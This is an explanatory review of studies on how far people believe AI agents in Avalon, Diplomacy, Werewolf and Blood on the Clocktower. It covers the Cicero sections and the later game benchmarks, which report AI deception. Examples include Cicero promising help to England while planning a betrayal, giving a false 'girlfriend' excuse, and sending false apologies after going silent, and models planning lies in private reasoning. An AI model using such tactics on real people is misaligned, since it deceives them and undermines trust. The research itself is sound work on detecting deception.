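West and Fendt recruited 30 undergraduates, 18 of whom had played Avalon before. Each met the principal investigator in person and played three games as the only human among the bots, once as an ordinary loyal player, once as the Assassin and once as Merlin. The three games usually took 15 to 20 minutes in total. Participants then rated their agreement with six statements.

| Statement about the bots | Agreed or strongly agreed |
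|---|---|
| Their utterances included direct communication | 87% |
| Their utterances included indirect communication | 83% |
| A human player could reasonably have produced their utterances | 87% |
| A human player could reasonably have made their picks and votes | 77% |
| Their utterances influenced my picks and votes | 73% |
| Their utterances made the game more fun | 90% |

The survey had no questions about whether participants believed particular statements or thought them sensible for the player to make. Its results therefore cannot show whether people believed true statements more often than false ones, or whether they were more likely to believe statements they thought sensible.

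The item closest to measuring belief asked about influence, and 22 of the 30 participants endorsed it. Influence is a poor stand-in for belief, since a player who distrusts Carlos may vote against a team because Carlos praised it. The answers are even harder to interpret because the question covered all three of a participant's games together. In two of those games, as Merlin and as the Assassin, participants already knew which side everybody was on and had no need to believe or doubt a claim like "David is resistance".

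The item about human-like utterances also has little to do with strategic sense. Participants especially enjoyed remarks such as "reject this trash" and "are you stupid?", which sound human but are not very shrewd.

West and Fendt conclude that they built a pipeline from DeepRole's probabilities to participants' understanding, but their survey doesn't establish that participants understood those probabilities. Participants read definitions of direct and indirect communication and agreed that the bots had produced both. Nobody asked them what they took "wow, interesting pick" to mean, and it would be surprising if many thought it meant the bot was 30% confident that the team was clean.

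Several features of the study probably pushed the scores up. Some participants were personal contacts of the principal investigator, who sat with them while they played, and others came from a class that offered extra credit. West and Fendt note that people who like Avalon may have been more willing to sign up. All six survey statements were favorable to the bots, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Participants also knew they were playing with bots, so the 87% who found the utterances human-like were judging whether a person could have said such things rather than trying to tell bots from people.

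The participants' inexperience is a more serious problem for studying belief. Only one had played more than 25 games of Avalon, and some participants approved teams that the mission results had already proved to contain a spy. Players who overlook such proof are unlikely to weigh a claim of 90% probability well.

West and Fendt expected experienced players to judge the bots more harshly than newcomers, but found no significant difference. They take this as a sign that the bots suit players of any background, but a sample of 30 people is too small to show that. Of the 18 people who had played Avalon, 12 (67%) found the bots' picks and votes human-like, compared with 11 of the 12 newcomers (92%). This difference may be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the result is not evidence that the two groups agree. The gap was smaller for the utterances, which 83% of experienced players and 92% of newcomers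 found human-like.

The talk also went only one way. Participants could not ask Carlos why he trusted David, question him to expose a contradiction, or try a lie of their own on the bots. Several said the experience felt more like a logic puzzle than a social game, and 63% asked for bots that could understand and answer them. The survey therefore measured responses to announcements that participants could not test through cross-examination, as people normally do in Avalon.

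The largest gap in West and Fendt's study is the lack of a comparison. They write that they had no clear group to compare with, but the same participants could have played some games against silent DeepRole bots and others against bots that chose their sentences at random. Comparing the scores would have shown whether the calculated content mattered or whether any lively chatter would have done as well. In *Strategist* (2024), ten people played Avalon against other agents, both with and without dialogue. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) went further. Its agent also keeps its calculated beliefs separate from its speech, and the study included a rival agent, did not tell participants that any players were bots, and had them rate each loyal player's comments.

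## Cicero's messages to human Diplomacy players

Researchers have asked people whether they believed each remark by Cicero, an AI agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. Cicero's human opponents could also question it, argue with it and lie to it. West and Fendt did not ask their participants whether they believed each remark an Avalon bot made.

### The rules of Diplomacy

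In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. A player wins by holding at least 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, players first negotiate privately in pairs, then simultaneously reveal the orders for all their armies and fleets. A unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to a different player. The powers start out fairly evenly matched, so players need this help to get ahead, but agreements are not binding.

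Diplomacy players hide their intentions rather than secret roles, and each set of orders exposes some of those intentions. If England promises to support Germany's move into Sweden but sends its fleet elsewhere, Germany finds out within minutes. England has broken a commitment, but that doesn't prove it lied, since it may have meant the promise and changed plans afterwards.

### How Cicero writes a message

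Meta presented Cicero in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe an agent with two main parts: a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it further on a collection of human games with about 12.9 million messages. Cicero produces a message in four steps:

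1. The planner predicts what each player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses a good response for Cicero.
2. The planner gives the language model an "intent", which lists the moves Cicero currently plans and the moves it wants from the recipient. It considers only moves that the recipient is likely to make, and picks the one that is best for Cicero.
3. The language model writes candidate messages to fit the intent.
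4. Filters remove candidates that are nonsensical, that contradict the intent, or that would probably leave Cicero worse off once the recipient had read them.

Avalocution has nothing like the last filter.

The planner revises Cicero's plan after every message Cicero sends or receives, so Cicero can describe its current plan accurately and then make different moves. Experts rated unfiltered messages from 126 game situations and found 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan and 87% consistent with the state of the board.

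Cicero's planner chooses moves only for the current turn. A model that imitates human players supplies the intended moves for later turns, so a promise about next year isn't based on planning. The planner also doesn't account for how a message might affect a relationship in the long run.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 online games without telling the 82 opponents that they were playing an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for the opponents, and no in-game message suggested that anyone had recognised it as an AI. This shows Cicero could pass as a person, but the opponents did not record which of its messages they believed.

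### Marking every message as truth or lie

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, had players in twelve human-only games label individual messages as truths or lies. The players admitted to 842 lies in 17,289 messages (4.9%). Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted these lies and found that only 286 were about moves. In others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or held something back, and more than half fitted none of the named categories.

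*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study led by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan, extended the method to games with Cicero. It is the most detailed record so far of which messages from an AI agent people believe. The researchers ran 24 games with two to four people in each. People filled 69 seats, and Cicero filled the other 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Each game lasted about three hours, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn.

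The researchers told the human players before the game that a computer would take part, and during the game asked them to guess which opponents were human. The human players marked each message they received as a truth or a lie, and each message they sent as a truth, a lie or neutral. They also entered their planned moves before each negotiation, so that the researchers could see whether the negotiation changed those plans.

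The games produced 27,665 messages. The table leaves out messages between copies of Cicero. The last two columns come from automatic detection.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient marked as lies | Sender marked as lies | Broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 1,005 (14.4%) | not available | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
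| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | not available | 273 (5.3%) | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |

People were twice as likely to mark a message as a lie if it came from Cicero, yet Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. Recipients marked 1,005 of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 53 of its messages contained a detected commitment that it broke, so at least 952 of the marked messages (95%) did not contain one.

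### How well people recognised each other's lies

Cicero cannot report which of its messages were lies, so nobody can calculate how many of its lies people caught. In messages between people, senders admitted to 45 lies, and recipients marked only five of them as lies.

Recipients correctly marked 11% of the lies. They also marked 157 of the other 2,231 messages as lies, a false-alarm rate of 7%. Of all the messages they marked, only 3% were lies, barely more than the 2% expected from marking messages at random.

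These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.25, almost the same as the average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. The match is partly luck, because five correct suspicions are too few for a precise estimate. If recipients had marked 162 messages as lies at random, they would have caught about three lies on average, and five or more about 20% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with recipients having no ability to detect lies. Recipients judged 91% of messages correctly, whereas somebody who believed every message would have been right about 98%.

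In a smaller check, Diplomacy experts labelled 1,868 messages that people had received from Cicero or other people in four of the games. The experts identified 12 lies. The recipients had marked five of these, a hit rate of 42%, and 284 messages that the experts did not consider lies, a false-alarm rate of 15%. This suggests that recipients had some ability to detect what the experts recognised as deception, but with only 12 lies, two or three different verdicts would change the hit rate considerably.

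The experts and the senders rarely agreed about what was a lie. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, the senders marked 75 as lies, and the experts recognised only three of those. The experts also judged 13 other messages to be lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* treats this as evidence that players' labels are sometimes wrong. In one case, England wrote that it was holding London, marked the message as true, and then moved its army to Edinburgh. But England may have changed its mind after sending the message. The sender is the better judge of whether a message was sincere, though an outsider who compares messages with orders is better placed to judge whether a player kept a promise.

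### Detecting broken commitments

To count broken commitments, the researchers had to extract promises from ordinary English. They used abstract meaning representation, a structured notation for recording who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from the earlier human games into this notation, and the researchers trained a parser on them. The parser turns "I'll go to Sweden" into a specific move by a specific unit. If that move is missing from the sender's final orders, the program counts a broken commitment. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a commitment.

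The researchers compared the program's output with expert labels on 4,792 messages. The program flagged 39 messages. The experts considered 20 of those deceptive, along with eight that the program missed. Its precision was 0.51, meaning the experts agreed with about half its flags, and its recall was 0.71, meaning it found about seven in ten of the messages the experts considered deceptive.

Some false alarms occur because the parser misreads conditions. Italy once agreed to retreat to Budapest "if Serbia gets dislodged", and the parser treated this as a promise to move to Serbia. The detector also checks only one previous message, so it misses agreements reached over a longer exchange. More seriously, it recognises only promises about particular moves, so it found nothing to check when a human playing Italy falsely agreed to an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey.

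Because the detector is so weak, the difference between Cicero's 0.76% and people's 1.5% is uncertain. The 19 false alarms in the expert check amount to about 0.4% of the messages. If that rate applied equally to Cicero and people, roughly half of Cicero's 53 apparent broken commitments would be errors, but only about a quarter of the 35 between people, and Cicero would look even more reliable by comparison. However, the researchers did not report the detector's accuracy separately for Cicero and people, and the parser may be more accurate on one kind of writing than the other. Cicero probably did not break promises about moves more often than people did, but these figures cannot show that it was more honest overall.

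### Following Cicero's suggestions and lying to it

The researchers counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that the recipient had not planned before the negotiation. People and Cicero made suggestions equally often, in about 8% of messages, but people followed other people's suggestions about twice as often as Cicero's. The persuasion detector is better than the one for broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

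As in the Avalon survey, influence does not show belief, since a player can distrust Cicero and still make a move it suggests because the move is good. The comparison may also be unfair to Cicero, which asks for moves it already expects the recipient to make. A suggestion could not count as successful persuasion if the recipient had already planned the move. The low rate also comes from a 2022 language model, and researchers have since tested the persuasiveness of much newer models outside Diplomacy.

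People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, but both are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent. This exaggerates the difference, because people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people, so a message to Cicero was between two and three times as likely to be a lie, not six. The researchers suggest that people lied more freely to Cicero because they thought it would not hold a grudge.

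Players in human-only games admitted to lying in 4.9% of messages, close to the 5.3% for messages to Cicero. Another possible explanation is that people lied to Cicero about as often as they usually lie to opponents, and were unusually honest with the few other humans in the game. The comparison is uncertain because the two sets of games differed in other ways and the later study used a looser definition of a lie.

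### Why people distrusted Cicero more

If people did band together against the bots, they may have been unusually trusting of each other, which could explain part of the gap in suspicion between human messages (7.1%) and Cicero's (14.4%). Cicero's rate would then partly reflect ordinary wariness towards opponents. Other possible explanations are that people distrusted Cicero because it was an AI, because its messages made little sense, or because it was winning.

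The AI label could explain the gap only if people had some idea which opponents were Cicero. The researchers measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of opponents called Cicero who were Cicero with the share of Ciceros that people identified. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game, and even first-time players reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero.

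The final F-score of 0.81 may show little ability to tell Cicero from humans. In a typical game with three people, each person faced four copies of Cicero and two humans. Someone who called all six opponents Cicero would be right about four and miss none, for an F-score of 0.80. The increase in the score during play could mean that people learned to recognise Cicero, or that they became more willing to call any opponent a bot.

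The players' guesses about who was Cicero could help test whether believing that a sender was an AI made them more suspicious. If it did, they should have marked more lies in messages from humans they mistook for Cicero, and fewer in messages from Cicero when they thought it was human. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* does not report this comparison. A stronger test would randomly tell some players that an opponent was an AI and tell others that the same opponent was human.

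Jonathan May, one of the researchers, puts more weight on incoherence. In the university news article *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), he calls Cicero's messages over the course of a game "garbage" and says they repeat things Diplomacy players have said before without reflecting what Cicero is doing. His criticism is compatible with a low rate of broken commitments, because the detector can assess only messages that name a move. About half of the annotated utterances in the human games contained no intended move.

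People may have taken Cicero's confused messages for lies, as they tend to do with clumsy speakers. Some survey answers fit this explanation. Of 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and only 17% agreed that AI players did. About half disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for human players. But players who distrusted Cicero for some other reason would probably have given similar answers. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking independent readers to rate each message for coherence without knowing who sent it, and then checking whether players were as suspicious of incoherent messages from people as of those from Cicero.

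Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, and a player about to lose to it had good reason to be wary of its proposals. But most copies of Cicero were not winning, since Cicero held 99 seats and only one player can win each game. Comparing messages sent from strong and weak positions would show how much Cicero's position affected people's distrust. If people doubted Cicero mainly because it was a threat, they should also have doubted human players who were ahead.

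Cicero's victories do not show that people believed it, either. The researchers ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, and in each game three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies that sent useful messages did hardly better than those that sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty range that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Messages might matter more against people, who respond to them differently, but Cicero clearly plays well without being trusted.

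### Whether Cicero deserved the distrust

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". The Meta team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its plans but "does not intentionally lie". The designers had a practical reason for this. According to Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, strong Diplomacy players tend to be honest because alliances make more complex strategies possible.

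In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion after reading transcripts of Cicero's games. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to trick England and invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they could attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain this, because Cicero had agreed to the betrayal before it made the promise.

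They also found cases in which Cicero broke agreements it had made. Once, after a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it explained its absence to a human player by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

These examples show that Cicero's messages were not always honest, but it is harder to tell whether they were lies. The promise to England was about what Cicero would do if somebody invaded later, and the planner does not control statements about later turns. The language model may have produced a reassuring promise because human players often write one in that situation. Meta's description of Cicero also doesn't mention any record of its own absences that the girlfriend story could contradict. Both messages were false, but the design does not establish that Cicero represented them as false and sent them for that reason.

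Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Under that definition, an AI agent can deceive without having beliefs. The definition also suits their interest in the harm to listeners. Cicero's last filter makes the charge of deception more plausible, because it removes messages likely to work against Cicero, including honest ones.

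*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of how this could mislead people without an openly false promise. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero, recalls that when Cicero planned something an ally would dislike, it often stopped writing to that ally, because the filter had rejected all of the language model's honest messages about the plan as harmful to Cicero.

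On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise and say it would have changed its orders if it had seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra suspects that Cicero picked this up from human players, who make similar excuses after going silent. The excuse was false, but he says it worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same person. Players often accepted the move as an honest mistake and kept cooperating.

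This is one person's recollection, with no count of how often people believed the excuse. But it illustrates why a listener might accept a false statement, since people do miss messages when negotiations are short. The detector used in the 2024 measurements would never flag this kind of excuse, because a claim about the past doesn't commit the speaker to a future move.

The two sets of findings can therefore both be right. Park and colleagues selected examples without estimating how common they were, while the 2024 study estimated how often Cicero broke one narrow kind of promise. Cicero could keep most of its promises about immediate moves and still mislead people about alliances, later turns and the reasons for its past actions, so some of the 1,005 suspicions may have been justified in ways that nobody measured.

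### Diplomacy research since Cicero

The research group behind the 2024 study has since looked for a better way to detect lies than asking players to rely on their own judgement. The method in *Should I Trust You?* uses the part of Cicero that estimates how good a position is for each player. For a proposal from a sender to a recipient, it calculates three quantities:

- **Bait:** how much the recipient would gain by accepting, if the sender kept the promise.
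- **Switch:** how much worse off a recipient who accepted would be if the sender broke the promise instead of keeping it.
- **Edge:** how much the sender would gain from the recipient's acceptance while following a different plan.

A proposal with high values on all three is attractive to the recipient but dangerous to accept, and the sender would gain by betraying it. The method uses these values and the message's wording to classify the message as a lie or not. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from the 2020 human-only games, 80 of which were lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1, a small language model that was given the message, the board and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves. The table also includes the human recipients from the 2024 games, who judged different messages.

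| Judge | Lies marked as lies | Truths marked as lies | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people, 2024 games | 11% | 7% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.26 |
| Method using bait, switch and edge | 24% | 0.1% | 2.35 |

Llama 3.1 caught far more lies than people did, but only because it labeled nearly half of all messages as lies. It was about as good as people at telling lies from truths. The new method was much better, though its figure depends on a single false alarm, and the researchers had trained it on other messages from the same twelve games. On a separate collection that included games with Cicero, reviewers confirmed 73% of the messages it flagged. The method misses most lies that do not propose a specific move. Still, the results suggest that calculating what a sender stands to gain can reveal deception that people miss when they read the messages. The researchers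 have not tested whether warnings from the method help people during play.

Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so Cicero's incoherence in particular is a poor guide to how people would respond to a current model. Later Diplomacy studies have mostly had models play one another. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used a language model to label 1,864 negotiation messages and found that more than 98% matched the sender's stated objectives. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) used AI judges to classify different models' promises and track which ones the models broke. Neither study shows whether a person would have believed the messages.

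*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares the tactics of people and language models, again with an AI judge. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) examines AI advice for weaker players. An adviser is meant to help the player, so trusting it is a different problem from trusting a rival. None of these studies repeats the 2024 experiment with a newer agent and has people mark each of its messages as true or false.

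## Language models playing Avalon with people

Avalocution's bots could not understand replies, and Cicero's language model dates from 2022. Researchers have since put more capable language models into hidden-role games with people, where the models read the chat and respond to accusations. These studies mostly recorded who won, how players voted and how people rated the agents afterwards. None of these measures directly shows whether anyone believed a particular statement.

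### Early trials

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent for seven-player Werewolf. The game has two werewolves, a seer, three ordinary villagers and a doctor, who protects one player each night. Each turn, a language model writes several different statements, and a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks one. When other players speak, the agent rates each speaker's reliability from 1 to 10. It labels all statements by speakers rated above 6 as potentially true and the rest as potentially deceptive, so a true remark by a suspected werewolf would be labeled potentially deceptive.

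The researchers recruited 160 people and told them which players were AI. In one set-up, six people played with either the trained agent, a simpler language-model agent or another person.

| Seventh player | Win rate as a villager | Win rate as a werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 36% | 67% |
| Simpler agent | 29% | 54% |
| Person | 38% | 66% |

The margins of error are five to eight percentage points, so the trained agent did about as well as a person. When it was a werewolf, it had a human partner, and these mixed pairs won as often as all-human pairs, even though the villagers knew which player was the AI. So the agent's lies can't have been a serious handicap, but the human partner may have done most of the successful lying.

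The Avalon trial in *Strategist* was much smaller. Ten people played 30 six-player games, each with one person and five agents. The agents won 33% of the time and the people 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the agent after each session, while an experimenter rated the people. The agent scored higher than people on concealing its role but lower on reasoning and cooperation. Differences between the raters could explain some of this, but the voting records support the result on concealment. The agent voted much the same way in every role, while people's votes varied with theirs, so an agent can hide its role well even if nobody believes what it says.

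### How GRAIL separates inference from talk

GRAIL, which Rahimirad and colleagues first presented in 2025, plays Avalon only on the loyal side. The researchers call the loyal side Good and the spies Evil. Their six-player version has four loyal players and two spies. It has no Merlin or Assassin, so loyal players have no secrets to protect.

A small puzzle shows why the researchers did not leave the reasoning to a language model. Two of five players are spies. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does a later one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain a spy, which accounts for both spies, so Eve is loyal. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to work this out. The researchers quote an answer that gives every player a 50% chance of being a spy.

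GRAIL infers the players' roles with a factor graph, a network that links uncertain quantities, in this case the roles, to the rules and evidence that constrain them. One link enforces the rule that exactly two players are spies. The other links use a neural network, trained on more than 100,000 online games with the chat left out, to estimate how likely each player is to be a spy given the record of teams, votes and mission results. An algorithm called belief propagation then passes these estimates around the graph until the beliefs about everyone's role stop changing.

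Chat affects these beliefs at only one point. For each player, the language model reads the conversation and GRAIL's current belief about that player, then answers whether the suspicion should be higher, lower or the same. GRAIL converts the answer into a starting probability that the player is a spy:

- **higher:** 0.5 + β
- **same:** 0.5
- **lower:** 0.5 − β

The researchers keep β near zero in the early rounds, when there is little evidence, and raise it later. With β at 0.15, an answer of "higher" sets the starting probability that a player is a spy to 0.65, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Because the language model can give only three answers, GRAIL gives a remark that nearly proves guilt the same weight as a vague bad impression.

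How much weight GRAIL should give the chat depends on how well its language model interprets it. With a small version of Llama (8 billion parameters), raising this weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.25 cut the accuracy of GRAIL's beliefs from 0.89 to 0.76. With the largest version (405 billion), accuracy stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. In games among AI agents, GRAIL won 75% of the time with the small model even when it ignored the chat in forming its beliefs.

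GRAIL's moves follow from its beliefs by fixed rules. It approves the first team automatically, and after that it approves only teams whose members all seem more likely to be loyal than not. The language model writes the messages, using the beliefs and the chat. Its instructions are to persuade the other players, arguing confidently if the belief is strong and admitting uncertainty if it isn't. Unlike Avalocution, GRAIL doesn't discard sentences that convey more confidence than its probabilities support.

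A loyal agent can therefore reason well and still say something false. Rahimirad and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to check loyal agents' messages for claims that contradicted the record of the game. In their example, a player named Kira says the last mission failed with Jane on it, but the team was Paul and Sam. GPT-4.1 flagged such errors in 9% of GRAIL's messages with the largest Llama model and 25% with the smallest. For agents that relied on DeepSeek-R1 for everything, the rates ranged from 20% to 33%. The true rates are probably a little lower, because in a test of 100 messages GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged four and missed one.

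The agent had no reason to deceive its own side, so these errors are not lies. But listeners may well take an error for a lie if they notice it, or may vote against Jane for no reason if they don't.

### The GRAIL games with people

For the human study, Rahimirad and colleagues recruited 44 students and put them in groups of three. In each game, two people were the spies and the third was a loyal player with three AI agents as teammates. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with agents that used OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, for both decisions and messages. The order alternated between groups, and there were 15 games with each agent. (One group was a person short, so a fourth AI agent filled in.)

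The researchers did not tell participants that any players were AI. They ran two groups in the same computer lab at the same time, so that each participant could see six people and assume they were all in one game. The agents' messages arrived a sentence at a time, with delays of five to seven seconds to imitate typing. Some participants still noticed that they were talking to bots.

#### Wins

The loyal side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini. Because the same people played with both agents, only groups in which the loyal side won with one agent and lost with the other help show which agent was better. The published statistics are consistent with eight groups winning only with GRAIL and two winning only with o4-mini. If the agents were equally good, a result at least this favourable to GRAIL would occur about 5% of the time. GRAIL was therefore probably the better agent,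 but the evidence is weak.

GRAIL also didn't need people to believe it in order to win. Approving a team takes four of the six votes, so the three GRAIL agents could block any team by voting together. The first mission needs only two members, and the second and fourth need three each. The agents could therefore win the game by filling these three missions themselves, if they got one more vote for each team. That vote could come from a spy who wanted to look loyal. The agents were also quick to recognise one another as loyal, but had more trouble working out people's roles.

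The agents needed their human teammate's support to some extent. The third and fifth missions require all four loyal players, and the spies win if the group rejects five teams in a row. But a person can vote for a team because its members have succeeded before, regardless of what the agents say about it.

#### Votes

Rahimirad and colleagues treated each vote as a prediction of whether the proposed team contained a spy, and measured accuracy with an F-score. GRAIL's votes were more accurate than the human players' (p = 0.007) and o4-mini's (p = 0.01).

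GRAIL's votes are good evidence of its beliefs, because after the first team they follow directly from those beliefs. People's votes are harder to interpret. A spy votes to get a spy onto the mission or to avoid suspicion. A loyal player may approve a doubtful team because one more rejection would lose the game. Every player also speaks before the vote, so even a sincere vote is a response to several statements, the mission record and the voter's own hunches. If an agent calls Sam a spy and the human teammate then rejects Sam's team, the teammate may have believed the agent or already suspected Sam.

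#### Ratings

After each game, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that a player "contributed to the success of the Good team" and made helpful suggestions or comments. The spies rated all four loyal players, including the human one, and the loyal participant rated the three agents.

| Raters and item | GRAIL | o4-mini | Human loyal player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies: contribution | 3.78 | 3.03 | 3.71 |
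| Spies: helpful comments | 3.88 | 2.95 | 3.57 |
| Loyal players: contribution | 3.90 | 3.50 | not rated |
| Loyal players: helpful comments | 3.69 | 3.40 | not rated |

With all raters combined, GRAIL scored significantly higher than o4-mini on both items. Rahimirad and colleagues also report that GRAIL's comments were significantly more helpful than those of human players (p = 0.035), but that the difference in contribution was not significant. The result for comments is fragile, because a simple one-tailed comparison of the two averages, with standard errors of 0.13 for GRAIL and 0.20 for people, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

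The ratings are hard to use as evidence of belief, mainly because 30 of the 44 raters were spies, who knew from the start that the agents were loyal. When GRAIL accused a spy, they could judge only how useful the accusation was to the other side, so their ratings reflect how strategically sensible the agent's statements seemed more than whether they believed them.

Only the 14 loyal participants had to decide whether to trust the agents, and their ratings favoured GRAIL by much less. The gaps were 0.40 points on contribution and 0.29 on comments, which could easily be chance, since each average had a standard error of 0.21 to 0.27. GRAIL's statements might have impressed people who knew the statements were right more than people who had to work out whether they were.

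Participants also gave their ratings after the game, when they knew who had won. GRAIL's side won more often, and people tend to think better of members of a winning team. Comparing ratings only among games that the loyal side won would remove much of this effect, but o4-mini had only four such games, which leaves little to compare.

Rahimirad and colleagues say that GRAIL often failed to present its reasoning persuasively and that its messages were repetitive. Players could still rate it highly for helpfulness, since a player can find a comment useful without being convinced by it.

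Even asking people about each statement would have had limited value in these games, because all the AI agents were loyal. Their false claims were mistakes, so they told few lies, if any. The answers could have shown how often people doubt an honest agent, but testing whether people can tell an agent's lies from its truths requires an agent that sometimes has reason to lie.

### AI agents as spies

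*Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, is one of the few studies in which people faced language models with an incentive to deceive them in Avalon. Participants played a web version of the game in one of three randomly assigned conditions, which differed in how many of the spies were AI agents. Spy teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human spy teams, and teams of one person and one AI agent did worst.

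A spy team's win rate comes closer to measuring successful deception than a loyal team's does, because spies usually need loyal players to approve a team that includes a spy. But a low win rate doesn't show that people saw through the agents' statements, because a spy who says plausible things can still lose by voting for the wrong teams or by sabotaging a mission so early that suspicion falls on only two people. The thesis examines chat logs, votes and the timing of actions to explain the results. Its abstract ranks the three conditions but gives no win rates, so it doesn't show how large the gaps between them are.

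The mixed team did worst, which is surprising because a human partner might be expected to make up for some of the AI's weaknesses. Poor coordination may be the reason. Avalon's spies can't confer in private, so each has to guess what the other will do, and if both sabotage the same two-person mission, they expose themselves at once. Two copies of a model may predict each other's behaviour better than a person and a model can. Another possibility is that the AI spy gave itself away after its partner had defended it, which made the partner look guilty too. Both explanations are speculative, but poor coordination should show up mostly in the mission results, and guilt by association in the chat.

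The result also differs from the Werewolf trial, in which mixed pairs of werewolves did as well as human pairs. Xu and colleagues had trained their agent specifically for the game, and werewolves choose their victims together at night. The simpler agent in that trial, without this training, won 54% of its games as a werewolf, while people won 66%. The difference is in the same direction as in *Secret Robot*, though chance could produce a gap of about this size.

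Rahimirad and colleagues also found language models weak as spies. In games among AI agents, spies using o4-mini lost 18 of 20 to a team of GRAIL agents. In 2025, the best-documented strength of AI in Avalon was finding spies, and it came largely from a calculation done outside the language model.

### Blood on the Clocktower and current models

Models have since become much better at deceiving one another. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had AI models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex game similar to Werewolf. The evil players know who their teammates are, and one of them is the Demon, who kills a player each night. The good players win if they execute the Demon. Almost every player has a special power, and some powers produce false information, so good players can unknowingly say false things.

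In each game, copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026). Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a gap of that size means the higher-rated player wins about 92% of games. The rating combines play on both sides, so it reflects skill at both lying and catching liars.

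In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon falsely claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power did not require staying alive, suggested in a private message that the Demon accuse him. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player who could learn an executed player's role then publicly confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

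The accusation was true, but it was meant to support a lie about the speaker's role. The good players' inference was sensible, assuming that evil players seldom give up their teammates. In terms of the updating rule, the evil team deliberately did something that listeners thought an honest player was much more likely to do than an evil one.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had identified the Demon. One evil player knew that she would become the new Demon if he died, and she noted in her private reasoning that the others would have no way to know. She joined the calls to execute him and argued that if the game continued after his death, the player claiming to be the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. The Saint's claim was true, and executing the Saint would have immediately lost the good team the game, but the Saint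 agreed to this test.

In these records, the models planned their deception in private messages and reasoning before carrying it out. The Cicero transcripts contain no such plans, and Cicero's false statements may have been imitations of what people write in similar situations. Patel picked these examples because they were striking, so they do not show how often the models lie this well.

Only language models judged these claims, and they can be gullible in ways that people may not be. In Rahimirad and colleagues' Avalon games, loyal agents using the largest Llama model did worse than those using a medium-sized one, because they agreed when spies simply asked to join the team. A person might have asked why the new Demon was so keen to plan the next execution, or might have agreed to her test as the Saint did.

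## Questioning two AIs when one may lie

RogueAI, a web game from the University of Trieste, gives players little to judge by besides the conversation, whereas Avalon players can also weigh an agent's statements against mission results and the remarks of several other players. A player asks each of two AI agents up to four questions, knowing that one must tell the truth and the other may lie. The player then shuts one off and wins if it was the one allowed to lie. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the game and a three-day trial at an Italian science festival.

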